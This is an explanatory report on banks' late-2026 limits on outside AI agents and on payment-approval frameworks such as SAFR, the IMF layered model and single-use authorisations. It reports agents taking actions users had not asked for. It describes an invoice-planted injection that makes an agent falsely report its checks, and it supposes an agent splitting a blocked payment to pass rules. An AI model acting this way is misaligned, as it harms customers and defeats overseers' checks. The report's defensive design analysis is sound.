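On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon told investors on a results call that letting in "just any outside agent" would be too risky for clients and the bank. That wording leaves room for approved agents later, and Dimon added that JPMorgan was building tools to protect customers. A spokesperson said the bank stops any agent it detects trying to log in with a customer's credentials (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). The bank still supports data sharing through open banking providers, which pass account data to other software with the customer's permission.

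Charles Schwab, a brokerage holding $13.3 trillion of client assets, followed on 14 October. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said on a results call that Schwab was stopping unauthorised agents that tried to log in for clients. According to the Chinese news agency 财联社, in *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限，戴蒙：客户授权后须自担责任* (2026), Wurster objected to agents that use a client's credentials to operate inside Schwab's systems without its control, but not to AI as such.

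Bank of America told CNBC the same day that it is limiting agents' access to consumers' deposits until it has worked out who is liable for the payments agents make, and that it believes a human should approve money leaving an account. Citigroup's policy also became public that week. Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi does not let outside agents log in to customers' accounts or carry out transactions on its digital platforms.

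The evidence on Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo is thinner. In *Scoop*, an Axios report published on 22 October, Mills (2026) cited unnamed sources who said Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents. Mills also listed Wells Fargo among the banks rushing to contain the risk, but did not report a ban there. Wells Fargo's clearest step was to change its terms a month later, making customers responsible for what their agents do.

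| Firm | Date | May an outside agent log in? | May it read account data? | May it move money? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | 13 October | No | Yes, through open banking providers | No |
| Charles Schwab | 14 October | No | Planned, through Schwab's own connection | No |
| Bank of America | 14 October | Restricted | Yes, through authorised connections | A person should approve |
| Citigroup | By 19 October | No | Yes, through certain open banking providers | No |
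| Morgan Stanley | Reported 22 October | No, according to unnamed sources | Not stated | No, according to unnamed sources |
| Wells Fargo | New terms from 24 November | No ban reported | Not stated | The customer answers for it |

These statements were mainly about individuals' accounts, so they may not affect the furniture maker if its treasury agent connects to the bank through a separate service for businesses.

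### Logging in, reading data and proposing a payment

Suppose a customer asks an agent to deal with a $640 electrician's bill. If the agent has the customer's password, it can log in and pay. If it can only read data, it can check that the balance covers the bill and remind the customer to pay it. A bank could also let the agent submit a draft payment naming the electrician and the amount. The bank would show the draft to the customer in its own app and send the money only after the customer approved.

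Read-only access is the most settled of these arrangements. Budgeting programs such as Quicken have had it for years, and Mills found that most banks allow it for agents or are moving toward allowing it. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September, reads balances, transactions and investments through the open banking company Plaid. Schwab plans to use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside data and tools. An outside model could look up a client's balance or Schwab's investment research but could not make a transfer.

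Letting an agent propose a payment is rarer. The closest existing service that Hong describes is from the German bank Scalable Capital, which opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August. The assistants can prepare trades that users must approve, but they cannot make payments or withdraw money, even with a user's approval. A bad trade can lose money, but the shares or cash stay in the customer's account, whereas a payment moves the money to someone else's.

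Human approval also depends on keeping the agent from logging in as the customer. An agent that has the customer's password, and perhaps controls the phone that receives security codes, could approve the transfers it proposes, and the bank would record them as approved by a person. A bank that wants meaningful approval therefore needs to block agent logins as well as require approval, although the two are often described as a stricter and a looser policy.

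### Bank of America's case for human approval

Of the six firms, Bank of America came closest to saying how agents might eventually make payments. According to 财联社, its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, stressed that a human should take part in authorising a transfer before the money goes out. The bank is also working with agent suppliers, partly to prevent customers from being unable to trace money an agent has moved. PYMNTS reports that they are writing liability rules together.

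It is unclear whether the bank wants a person to approve every payment. American banks already pay recurring bills automatically once the customer has approved the arrangement, and a mandate for an agent could work in a similar way. The instruction "Pay my electricity bill each month, up to $200" involves a human decision, even though nobody looks at the March bill before it is paid. If the bank requires approval of every payment, the customer would have to approve the March bill too. This stricter reading is closer to the natural meaning of approving money that leaves an account, but the bank has not published detailed rules.

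Approval would help customers by letting them see the payee and the amount while they can still refuse. Customers also seem to want it, since consumers told PYMNTS's researchers that an agent should ask permission before completing a purchase.

The customer's approval would also help the bank, because it would weaken any later claim under Regulation E that the payment was unauthorised. The bank would no longer have to reconstruct what the customer told the agent. These are legitimate reasons to want approval, but the rule would shift some losses from the bank to the customer.

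### Unauthorised access, lost money and unclear liability

The banks' first reason is that agents are already inside customers' accounts without permission. Mills explains that the missing permission is usually the bank's, since the customer had given the agent their login. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* also says that sharing a password with an unvetted agent breaks the bank's terms. Customers who do this have taken a risk, but nobody has stolen from them.

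More worryingly, Mills's sources said that some agents had telephoned call centres or appeared to take actions that their users had not asked for. This is some evidence that agents exceed their instructions in bank accounts, but the sources gave no figures for cases or losses, and Morgan Stanley's spokesperson said the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

Banks have better support for a related complaint, that they often cannot tell who is using an account. Older bots were recognizable by their timing and the way they moved through a site, and they did not connect from the customer's own device. According to Digital Transactions (2026), a payments trade publication, newer agents behave differently, and banks cannot reliably distinguish them from the customers they act for. In June, before any of the restrictions, two industry leaders similarly argued that banks had not built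 their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer, according to *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026).

Schwab detects and blocks Muse dozens of times a week, according to PYMNTS. That is a small number for a firm of Schwab's size, so either few clients are trying to use Muse this way or many attempts get through.

Better identification could remove much of this problem. Meta and the customer-service AI company Sierra are developing a standard called Poppy, under which a personal agent would identify itself and show that it had the customer's permission. A bank could then treat a known agent differently from a thief's program. If the large banks still refused identified agents with clear permission, the security argument would look weaker.

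A simpler remedy for Bank of America's concern about tracing money is a reliable log of each transfer, which would work whether or not a person had approved the transfer beforehand. Suppose an agent sends $5,000 from a current account to an investment app, which passes it to a fund. The bank knows only that the app's bank received $5,000. If the agent company goes out of business or keeps poor records, the customer may have trouble finding the fund. Approval helps only if the customer can see the final destination, and the first transfer may name only the app.

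Liability is the hardest of the three to fix because the banks cannot settle it alone. No federal law comprehensively divides responsibility among an agent's developer, the business that deploys it and the person who uses it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee in September that AI laboratories should not receive immunity and that developers should answer for their products. Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the banks' restrictions, and that officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise autonomous systems.

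### The money in idle accounts

Critics believe the banks also want to protect their low-interest deposits. Americans keep large sums in current accounts that pay almost nothing, and an agent could move that money whenever it found a better rate. In September, Torsten Sløk, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, warned that AI assistants could cause a kind of bank run. The software would be moving deposits to earn more interest, rather than because depositors feared that the bank would fail.

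Sløk compared the average rate on American current accounts, about 0.1%, with the 3.3% to 5% that some online banks and investment platforms pay. An agent that made a single transfer of $10,000 from an average account to one of these would earn its user about $320 to $490 more a year.

The banks would lose roughly what their customers gained. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, or 16% of their liabilities. According to Albu, paying 3% on those balances would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. This is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because the cost would only be that high if the banks paid interest on every dollar, including money customers need for next week's bills. Even a fifth of that cost would be more than $9 billion a year. Sløk was also concerned about borrowers,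 because banks fund loans with these cheap deposits.

Charlie Scharf, the chief executive of Wells Fargo, replied on his bank's results call on 13 October that people were greatly exaggerating the threat. He argued that accounts with higher rates have existed for a long time and that customers who want one can open it online within minutes. He is right about customers who follow interest rates, but most of the idle money presumably belongs to people who have never compared them, and an agent would do that for them. Other lenders seem less relaxed, since Albu reports that American banks have raised the movement of idle deposits with regulators.

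This evidence does not prove that the banks restricted agents to protect their deposits, since security concerns alone would give a bank good reason to block shared passwords. The commercial explanation is more persuasive when the restriction also covers transfers to the customer's own account at another bank. If the second bank has confirmed who owns the account, such a transfer carries less risk of fraud than a payment to a stranger, but it costs the first bank the most. Brazil, by contrast, lets software move customers' money between their own accounts under rules the customers have approved in advance.

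Bank of America's approach would only partly protect its deposits. A customer whose agent finds an account that pays $400 a year more needs to approve only one transfer. Approval would hinder an agent more if it moved money between competing banks every week, because many people would tire of the requests.

### Smart Cash, Charley and the banks' own agents

The banks that restrict outside agents are developing their own. PYMNTS reports that JPMorgan is building a sweep called Smart Cash. A sweep automatically moves spare cash from one account to another, usually to earn more interest. Customers normally agree to a sweep once, setting the amount they want to keep available, and don't approve each transfer. It is not yet clear whether Smart Cash will work this way or require approval each time.

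If JPMorgan follows the usual pattern, it will let its own software move money without the human approval that Bank of America wants. This is defensible because a mistake normally leaves the money in the customer's name, as with transfers between a payer's own accounts on Pix. JPMorgan also controls the software, knows what the customer agreed to and would find it hard to blame anyone else for an error. But the same design would keep the money with JPMorgan or its partners, so Smart Cash fits the commercial explanation as well as the safety one.

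Schwab is introducing its own AI assistant, Charley. It is unclear from descriptions of Charley whether it can move money or only answer clients' questions, so Schwab is weaker evidence of a double standard than JPMorgan.

Citigroup's new terms state that customers can use Citi's own agents without the extra liability that comes with an outside one, according to the Korean journalist 송 (2026), in *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다*. 송 argues that banks see agents as a competitive threat as well as a security risk, and that they will fight to control agents if people start making most of their financial decisions through them.

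### How much of the refusal irrevocability explains

The October restrictions also cover transfers that are slower or safer than instant payments, such as moving money between a customer's current and savings accounts, or scheduling a bill for the following week so that the customer has time to cancel it. If irrevocability were the main reason for the restrictions, the banks could have blocked agents from instant payments and allowed these other transfers.

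The refusal is this broad partly because the same login allows both a transfer to savings and an instant payment to a stranger. A bank that rejects agents' logins therefore blocks every action. Schwab's planned connection is separate from the login, and Schwab could choose exactly which actions to allow, but it still intends to exclude transfers.

Mistakes do cost more when a payment cannot be reversed. Digital Transactions compares agents with Zelle, an American service for sending money quickly between bank accounts. Fraudsters exploited Zelle's speed and irreversibility, and banks, regulators and consumers then argued for years about who was responsible. A bank that remembers those disputes will not want to repeat them over agents. Bill Demchak, the chief executive of the bank PNC, made a similar argument in November, saying that companies cannot break things and fix them later when real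 money is involved.

Even with a right to reverse payments, the bank's main difficulty would still be finding out what the customer had allowed the agent to do. Suppose a customer demands the return of $900 because the agent had permission to spend only $300. The bank would have to find out what the limit was before taking the money back from a seller who may have done nothing wrong. Irrevocability makes it more important to establish the agent's permission beforehand, but the uncertainty exists with every kind of payment.

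### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

Card payments show the same difficulty. A panel discussed them in November at the annual conference of The Clearing House, which runs RTP, and considered how banks could verify what a shopper had delegated to an agent. PYMNTS reports that credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase. Someone who asks for running shoes under $120 and receives a $240 pair could therefore have different rights depending on whether the agent used a credit or debit card.

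AI agents can get more access than their task requires. An agent buying a pair of shoes for up to $120 needs to make only one payment, but a bank login gives it access to all the customer's accounts at that bank. A mandate limited to that purchase would reduce the possible loss and give the bank a record to check after a complaint.

A New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions. Demchak agrees that developers should be directly responsible. This position serves a banker's interests, but it also has a sound basis, because the provider can correct the software and is more likely than the bank to have a record of the customer's instructions. The provider's responsibility is harder to establish when the instructions were vague, such as "Buy me some decent shoes", because they set no clear limit for the agent to exceed.

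The banks have been assigning the losses to their customers. In late October, Bank of America asked customers by email not to share passwords with AI assistants, and said that anyone who did was "responsible for activity resulting from that access". Keverenge (2026) notes in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* that the warning does not override federal protection against unauthorised transfers. PNC changed its terms on 18 November, and Citizens, another large bank, sent its customers a similar warning that week.

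Citi went further with a new clause that treats everything an outside agent does with a customer's login as approved by the customer, even if the agent misunderstands an instruction or exceeds its limits. If the login leaks from the agent, the customer is also responsible for what the thief does with it. Citi accepts no duty to check whether an agent's actions match the customer's instructions. It makes an exception where the law requires a different result, which could matter a great deal for stolen logins under Regulation E. 송 cites an assessment that no court or regulator seems to have tested the question.

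Wells Fargo's terms, which took effect on 24 November, are similar. The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) reports that the terms treat any transaction an agent makes with the customer's login as directly approved by the customer, subject to consumer protection law. This approval is a legal assumption that applies even if nobody has looked at the payment. It gives the bank much of the protection of real approval without giving the customer a chance to catch a mistake.

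California is examining whether major banks' terms unfairly shift losses to customers who give AI agents access to their accounts, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (8 December 2026). If banks have to drop those terms, they will bear more of the losses when an agent goes wrong and will have a stronger reason to ask the customer to approve a transfer before sending it.

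## Singapore, the IMF and the Bank of England on checking agents' payments

Singapore's central bank has backed a way to let agents make payments, while the large American banks keep outside agents away from customers' money. In July 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and eight companies published a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). Under SAFR, a bank's software checks every payment an agent proposes and refers only some of them to a person. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend a similar division in their International Monetary Fund note, but warn that waiting for a person can leave somebody short of cash.

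According to PYMNTS, the eight companies include JPMorgan Chase, HSBC, Mastercard and Visa. JPMorgan's inclusion is consistent with its American policy of blocking agents that log in with a customer's password, because SAFR covers agents that a bank has registered.

### How SAFR checks a payment

Suppose the furniture maker is in Singapore and uses a treasury agent that its bank provides. The company's mandate lets the agent pay listed suppliers up to S$20,000 per payment. To pay the timber supplier S$18,400, the agent has to submit a "governance envelope" rather than send the order directly. The envelope is a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. It might contain the amount, the payee, the invoice, the matching purchase order and a list of the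 checks the agent ran.

The bank's software must match the agent to an entry in a register before it checks anything else. This is difficult because, as Boksic (2026) points out in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, an agent and a human developer using the same connection can look identical in a bank's logs, and no register can fix that. Boksic's employer sells software that monitors such connections, but American banks have described the same problem.

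Next, the software retrieves the rules that apply to the payment from the controls repository. These rules come from regulation, the bank's policies and product terms, and the customer's mandate. Some are tests with a definite answer, such as whether S$18,400 is below the limit. Others concern the AI, such as whether the evidence in the envelope is good enough, and often yield only a probability.

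A decision engine then applies the rules and chooses one of four outcomes. The bank records the decision in an audit log. Software can add entries to the log, but nobody can alter old ones without leaving a trace. The log holds the envelope, the mandate, the outcome, the rules that led to it and the time each stage took. A bank could use those times to measure its approval latency, and a customer who disputes a payment would have a record of what the agent had permission to do.

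An attacker who plants instructions in an invoice could make the agent submit an envelope with a false but consistent account of its own checks. A manager who reads only the envelope would then approve the payment for reasons that the attacker wrote. Boksic suggests comparing the envelope with an independent record of what the agent actually did. That would expose an invented check, but a genuine check of a forged document would still match the record.

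### One payment and four outcomes

SAFR calls the outcomes auto-execute, observe, escalate and deny. Each bank writes its own rules, so two banks could handle the timber payment differently. The table shows one plausible set of results.

| What the software finds | Outcome | What a person can do |
|---|---|---|
| A listed supplier, its usual account and a normal amount | Execute | Look at the payment in a routine review |
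| The same, but the agent has never before paid this supplier on a Sunday | Execute and flag | Review it soon and ask for the money back if it was wrong |
| The supplier's account number has changed since the last invoice | Pause | Phone the supplier, then approve or refuse |
| The order is for S$184,000, above the S$20,000 limit | Deny | Correct the order, or pay by another route |

The flag is much less useful for an instant payment than for a scheduled one, which a manager could still cancel. It suits payments that are probably right and that the bank hopes to learn from.

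Denying the payment is safer, but if the timber really did cost S$184,000, the supplier waits until somebody notices that the agent has failed to pay. A bank that expects genuine large invoices would do better to pause large payments for approval and deny only those that nobody should be able to approve, such as payments from an unregistered agent or to a payee on a sanctions list.

### What triggers the pause, and what happens if nobody answers

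According to Boksic, five factors calibrate the decision engine:

- whether the action is reversible
- how much money is involved
- how badly a mistake would affect the customer
- how sensitive the action is for regulators
- how new or unusual it is

Irreversibility is therefore a reason to pause a payment, but not always a sufficient one. A S$40 payment for screws is as final as the S$18,400 payment for timber, yet a bank could reasonably let the payment for screws through because the possible loss is small.

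The factor is most useful for choosing between kinds of payment. A bank might let an agent make a card payment or a transfer between the company's own accounts, but pause an instant payment of the same size to a stranger. The factor hardly helps a bank choose which instant payments to pause, because all of them are final. For that, the bank has to rely on the amount, the payee and any unusual features. It could refine the factor by asking how likely the payee is to return the money. A supplier the company has used for ten years would then score better than an account opened last week, though neither payment is legally reversible.

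SAFR criticises how companies currently involve people. Boksic quotes its description of a typical escalation as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline and no record for auditors. SAFR calls for the person to receive the evidence in a consistent form. But neither Boksic nor Rajah & Tann Asia says what happens to a payment if nobody approves or refuses it.

A bank that adopts SAFR has to decide what happens when an approver doesn't respond, since managers are sometimes away. For an instant payment to a supplier, the bank should treat silence as refusal. A late fee on S$18,400 is likely to be far smaller than the loss of the whole sum, and the company can still pay on Monday. Paying wages or margin calls (demands from a broker for more collateral, often due the same day) even a few hours late can do real damage, so for these the bank could pass the request to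 a second approver after, say, 30 minutes. Executing the payment automatically once the time runs out would defeat the purpose of the pause, because an attacker could send the request in the middle of the night, when approvers are unlikely to respond.

### What SAFR and Singapore's other guidance require

SAFR is not binding. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), it is not regulatory guidance, a statement of what supervisors expect, or an indication of what future guidance will contain. MAS doesn't run a SAFR service, so each bank has to build or buy the four components. Rajah & Tann Asia reports that companies have already applied the framework to payments and treasury operations, but gives no figures for errors, pauses or delays.

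MAS is preparing separate guidelines on managing AI risk, which will carry more weight. According to Ang and Samynathan (2026), in *Fintech 2026*, the draft covered AI agents and the consultation closed on 31 January 2026. In August, MAS confirmed to parliament that the guidelines cover agents. PYMNTS reports that the guidelines will set out principles rather than fixed technical rules, so they probably won't name an amount above which a person must approve a payment.

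Singapore also has general guidance for any organisation that uses agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, the government agency for the digital economy, recommends human approval at significant points in a task, "such as high-stakes or irreversible actions". In May, Sylvia Lim, a member of parliament, asked what would turn the framework from a voluntary code into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors (MDDI (2026)).

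An organisation could follow IMDA's framework and still let its agent make the S$40 payment for screws without approval, although the wording, if taken literally, would require approval of every instant payment. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. At the highest, a person reviews every action, and at the lowest, a person only observes and may audit the agent's work later. Of the two levels in between, one requires approval before any payment. The other requires approval only at critical steps, and IMDA's examples of these include a payment "above a predefined amount".

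IMDA gives more attention than SAFR's summaries do to whether approvers are checking what they approve. It recommends regular audits of human oversight because people tend to trust a system that is usually right (automation bias). The version published in May adds that organisations can monitor how often people overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. A manager who approved 200 payments in two seconds each probably didn't open the invoices. A low refusal rate is harder to interpret, because the manager may be inattentive or the agent may be performing well.

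### The IMF note's three layers

Davidovic and Tourpe start from a difference between AI models and payment systems. A language model samples its answers from probabilities, so it can propose different payments for the same invoice on different days. Developers can make a model more predictable but cannot guarantee that it will give the same result twice. A payment system such as FedNow or SEPA Instant, however, has to process identical orders in the same way, because banks and courts need to know when money has moved.

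Their solution confines the model to the first of three layers, where an agent turns a loose instruction into a definite proposal. If the furniture maker tells its agent to "pay our suppliers as late as we can without a fee", the agent might read the timber invoice, choose Thursday and propose paying $18,400 over FedNow. The second layer uses fixed rules to check the proposal against the mandate, the spending limit and the sanctions lists. It then accepts or rejects the proposal, and should give the same answer every time. The third layer is the payment system, which settles the accepted order without changing or reinterpreting it.

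People still decide the rules. Once somebody has set a limit of $20,000, the agent cannot raise it, whatever its reasoning. This protects well against an agent that misunderstands its task or follows instructions hidden in an email, provided that the agent has no other way to reach the payment system.

The arrangement has a gap because the middle layer can return a failed proposal to the agent for revision, and an agent pursuing its goal may look for a version that passes. If the rules block a payment of $36,800, the agent could propose two of $18,400. A daily limit would prevent this, as would a rule that sends any proposal revised after a refusal to a person.

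SAFR and the IMF model differ slightly on the role of probability in the decision. Some of SAFR's controls are probabilistic, such as a judgement about how unusual a payment is. Davidovic and Tourpe allow a fraud model to inform the middle layer but not to authorise anything. A bank can satisfy both by turning a score into a fixed rule, such as sending any payment with a risk score above 80 to an employee. Everyone can then see why the payment stopped, even if the score was wrong.

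The layers do not settle who is legally responsible. Most payment law traces an order to an instruction from the account holder, but an account holder may have given an agent only a set of limits and no instruction for the particular payment. Davidovic and Tourpe think the law needs a broader idea of authorisation, based on mandates that a bank can verify. Until legislators adopt one, a customer whose agent stays within its mandate but pays a thief faces the uncertainty that exists in Britain and the United States.

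### The case for approving large payments and for a way to stop the agent

Davidovic and Tourpe argue that a person should approve or be able to intervene in high-risk or high-value payments, because agents act very fast and errors may be impossible to reverse once a payment is final. They suggest thresholds above which approval is necessary, though they name no amount, as well as screens that show supervisors what agents are deciding and a manual override. They describe their note as a framework for discussion, and their views are not necessarily the IMF's.

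Davidovic and Tourpe also want a "kill switch" that stops an agent from paying. It would help most when an agent repeats an error, because a manager could stop further payments without having examined the earlier ones. But it cannot recover payments that have already settled. An attacker who gained control of the switch could also halt a company's payments, and a single central switch could stop far more than the faulty agent. They therefore prefer several switches in different places, with graduated responses. A bank might begin by blocking payments to new payees while still allowing wages to be paid.

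They concede that human approval is not enough when failures happen quickly or in clusters. If a fault sends 500 proposals to one manager in ten minutes, the manager has 1.2 seconds to review each, so approval works as a safeguard only if automatic limits keep the queue short.

### How waiting for approval can raise liquidity risk

Liquidity risk is the risk of not having cash when a payment is due, even with enough money overall. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that human approval can increase this risk, because companies and banks plan their payments as a whole and one delay can disrupt the others.

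Suppose the furniture maker has $10,000 in its current account. Its agent plans to move $30,000 from savings at 14:00, pay the timber supplier $18,400 at 14:05 and pay $15,000 in tax at 14:10. If the transfer from savings needs approval and the manager is in a meeting until 16:00, both payments will fail because the current account cannot cover either of them. The approval requirement will have delayed the safest of the three transactions, which only moves money between the company's own accounts.

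If the manager holds up the timber payment instead, the furniture maker has more cash than planned and the supplier has less. The supplier may have intended to pay its staff with that money. A payment between banks can be worth millions, and if it is late the receiving bank might have to borrow for a few hours or postpone payments to others. So the person who approves slowly does not always bear the consequences.

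Delay can also weaken a hedge, a transaction that protects against price changes. Suppose the company owes €100,000 for a machine and its agent proposes buying the euros at $1.10 each. If the rate has risen to $1.12 by the time the manager approves, the machine costs $2,000 more. The rate could equally have fallen, but the company was buying the euros early to avoid that uncertainty.

This warning conflicts with the recommendation that precedes it, because Davidovic and Tourpe most want a person to approve the largest payments, and delaying those affects cash positions the most. Companies can reduce the conflict by approving known payments the day before, approving linked payments together, and exempting transfers between their own accounts. These measures do not help with a large payment that arises unexpectedly in the afternoon.

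The note attributes the warning to the Bank of England's *Summary of AI Roundtables* from February 2026. A summary of discussions can be good evidence of what participants worry about, but it doesn't measure the problem. The mechanism is convincing, but Davidovic and Tourpe add no figures for how long approvals take or how much the delays cost.

Agents could also cause a liquidity problem by paying without delay. If many companies use similar models, their agents may all pay or hold on to cash at the same time, which Davidovic and Tourpe count among the risks to payment systems. Human approval might spread these payments out, but not if treasurers all approve them at the same time of day.

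### Where the Bank of England and the others disagree

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in 2026 that having a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic. This is consistent with the IMF note, in which Davidovic and Tourpe ask for human approval only of high-risk or high-value payments. IMDA likewise accepts that continuous oversight of everything agents do is impractical at scale. SAFR's automatic outcomes rest on the same view, and none of the four proposes that a person approve each payment.

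An "agent action" is also much smaller than a payment. To pay one timber invoice, an agent may open an email, read a file, search the purchase orders and query the bank balance. A company could require human approval of every payment and still leave nearly all of its agent's actions unsupervised. Breeden's statement is therefore compatible with Bank of America's view that a human should approve money leaving an account. However, a company that pays thousands of small invoices would find approving each payment just as unrealistic.

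The three sources differ on how irreversibility should affect approval. Under IMDA's wording, it is enough to require human approval. In SAFR, it is one factor that a small amount can outweigh. Davidovic and Tourpe use it mainly to argue for some way to interrupt a payment before it settles, which a rule or a kill switch can provide as well as a person can. SAFR's approach is better for instant payments because it can treat small purchases differently from large ones. IMDA's rule is simpler and harder for a bank to argue its way around, which may matter in fields where irreversible actions are rare.

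They also leave the hardest question to each institution, which is where to set the threshold between small and large payments. The answer depends on the likely loss, the reviewer's ability to catch it and the harm from delay. A company can estimate these for its own payments.

### Signed mandates under AP2

An approval offers little protection if the payment can change afterwards. One way to prevent this is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical standard for agents' payments that Davidovic and Tourpe place in the middle layer of their model. Under AP2, the user digitally signs a mandate that identifies the agent and states what it may do, within what limits and under what conditions. The signature lets the bank verify who signed and detect any later change, so an agent cannot raise a $20,000 limit to $200,000 undetected.

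The mandate also means the customer doesn't have to hand over a password. Payment companies have introduced similar tokens that let an agent use a payment method its owner has approved without receiving the card number or login. This would address one of the American banks' main objections to outside agents.

The more narrowly the user writes an AP2 mandate, the more tightly it ties the approval to a payment. If the mandate covers $18,400 to one account for one invoice, the agent cannot change the amount or the payee without going outside it. If it covers all listed suppliers up to $20,000, the signature does not tie the approval to any particular invoice.

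### An approval that works once

Das (2026), in *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement*, would close this gap by treating a mandate as only one input to the decision. This is the Internet-Draft whose examples include software that obtains approval for 50.00 and pays 5,000.00. Under its proposal, the furniture maker's payment would go through five steps:

1. Software writes the amount, currency, payee, payment network and purpose in a standard form. From these it calculates a digest, a short code that changes if any of the details change.
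2. It checks the mandate, the payee and the amount. Above a preset limit, it asks the finance manager to approve.
3. Once the manager approves, it issues an authorisation for that digest alone. The authorisation works once and expires soon afterwards.
4. Immediately before releasing the payment, the bank calculates the digest again from the live order. If the two codes differ, no money moves.
5. The bank marks the authorisation as used and sends the payment in a single operation.

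The standard form in the first step prevents trivial mismatches, such as 150 against 150.00. If a thief replaces the timber supplier's account number after the manager has approved the payment, the codes differ and the bank refuses it. The bank also refuses if the agent uses an approval for an internal transfer to send an instant payment to another bank. European dynamic linking already ties a customer's authentication to an amount and a payee, and Das adds the network and the purpose.

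In Das's example the authorisation lasts ten seconds, starting only after the manager approves, so the manager is not hurried. The short limit stops an approved order from sitting in a queue overnight and going out after the bank has learned that the payee is a fraudster. Das is firm that if nobody approves in time, the payment does not happen. The same rule would supply the default missing from SAFR's summaries.

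Making each authorisation single-use also prevents some duplicate payments. A computer that crashes halfway through a payment may restart without a record of whether the money went. Das proposes that it record the authorisation as used and the payment as pending before it sends anything, so that a second attempt finds the record. But the draft's pseudocode checks whether the authorisation has been used, not whether the company has already paid the invoice. If the agent presents the same timber bill on Friday and again on Monday, and the manager approves it both times, the company pays the supplier twice, for a total of $36,800.

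A file of 300 invoices counts as 300 payments. The treasurer can sign the whole file only if the approval lists each payment's digest. Otherwise, somebody could insert an extra row. For small routine payments, a person can approve limits in advance, such as named suppliers, one network and at most €500. Each payment within those limits still needs its own single-use authorisation, which software issues without asking anyone. A payment to a new payee or for a larger amount goes back to a person for approval. An agent may propose payments under these rules, but it should not be one of the approvers for payments above the limit.

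The last check belongs in the part of the bank's system that releases the money, where an agent with the company's login cannot bypass it. Any other route to the same network needs the check too. Das gives the example of a company that requires two people to approve payments made on screen, while its software connection accepts payments without that approval.

The extra work should take between 1 and 10 milliseconds for a routine payment, well within SEPA Instant's ten-second limit. That range is a design target, and Das reports no tests. As a first step, a bank would try the check for three months on one payment route that a new agent uses, and count mismatches, repeated attempts and added delay.

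The draft has no official standing. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, and anyone may submit one. Das, an independent inventor and the sole author, submitted the draft for information, not as a proposed standard. It expires on 28 February 2027 unless Das replaces it or the IETF takes it further. Das links its concepts to an international patent application, so a bank that wanted to use the design might have to ask about a licence.

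## Two Citigroup errors: what approval and later review each caught

A single-use authorisation can ensure that a bank sends exactly the payment a manager approved, but the manager may still have approved the wrong payment. Two errors at Citigroup help show how far a bank can rely on its approvers. In August 2020, three people let through a transaction that mistakenly sent about $900 million to lenders. In April 2024, two employees let through a mistaken credit of $81 trillion to a customer's account. Bank staff entered both transactions by hand, and neither involved an AI agent or an instant payment system. The first went out by wire transfer, and the second never left the bank.

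### How three people approved the Revlon payment

Citibank, Citigroup's main bank, administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, passing Revlon's payments on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020, some lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a new one, and Revlon decided to pay all the lenders the $7.8 million in interest that had built up. The principal of about $894 million was not due for another three years, and nobody intended to pay it early.

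The facts come from the Second Circuit's 2022 federal appeal opinion in *Citibank, N.A. v. Brigade Capital Management, LP*. The easiest way to make the exchange in Flexcube, Citibank's loan software, was to enter it as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. Flexcube wired out every payment by default, so staff then had to divert the principal to an internal "wash account" to keep the money in the bank. The manual required them to tick three boxes, "front", "fund" and "principal", and enter the wash account's number for each, but they ticked only "principal".

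Citibank required one person to enter the transaction, a second to check it and a senior manager to approve it. All three believed that selecting one box was enough to send the principal to the wash account. The first employee emailed the checker that the principal was going there, and the checker emailed the manager the same. The manager replied, "Looks good, please proceed. Principal is going to wash."

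Flexcube then showed the checker a warning that money would leave the bank, but not how much. The checker expected $7.8 million of interest to leave and clicked "yes" to continue. A warning that nearly $902 million was about to leave would probably have stopped the transaction. The approval screen for an agent's payments should therefore show the total leaving the account, not only the agent's description of the payment.

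Software could also have caught the error. Revlon had sent Citibank only enough money for the interest, so a rule against paying lenders more than the borrower had supplied would have blocked the principal payment.

### The morning review and the recall requests

Citigroup also missed the first chance to notice the mistake afterwards. Less than an hour after the payment, the employee who had entered it sent the checker screenshots that listed both the interest and the $894 million as paid. The sender saw nothing wrong, still believing that the principal had gone to the wash account.

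At about nine the next morning, the checker began a routine comparison of the previous day's debits and credits, and by 9:37 had reported that the principal seemed to have left the bank. The same person had clicked "yes" about 15 hours earlier, but found the error this time because the morning's records showed where the money had gone, not just where colleagues had thought it was going when they wrote their emails.

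Staff initially blamed a software fault, and Citibank sent the first recall notices at about 2:25 p.m., almost five hours after discovering the error. By then, four of the investment managers who later refused to return the money knew about the payment, and none of them had asked Citibank or Revlon whether it was a mistake.

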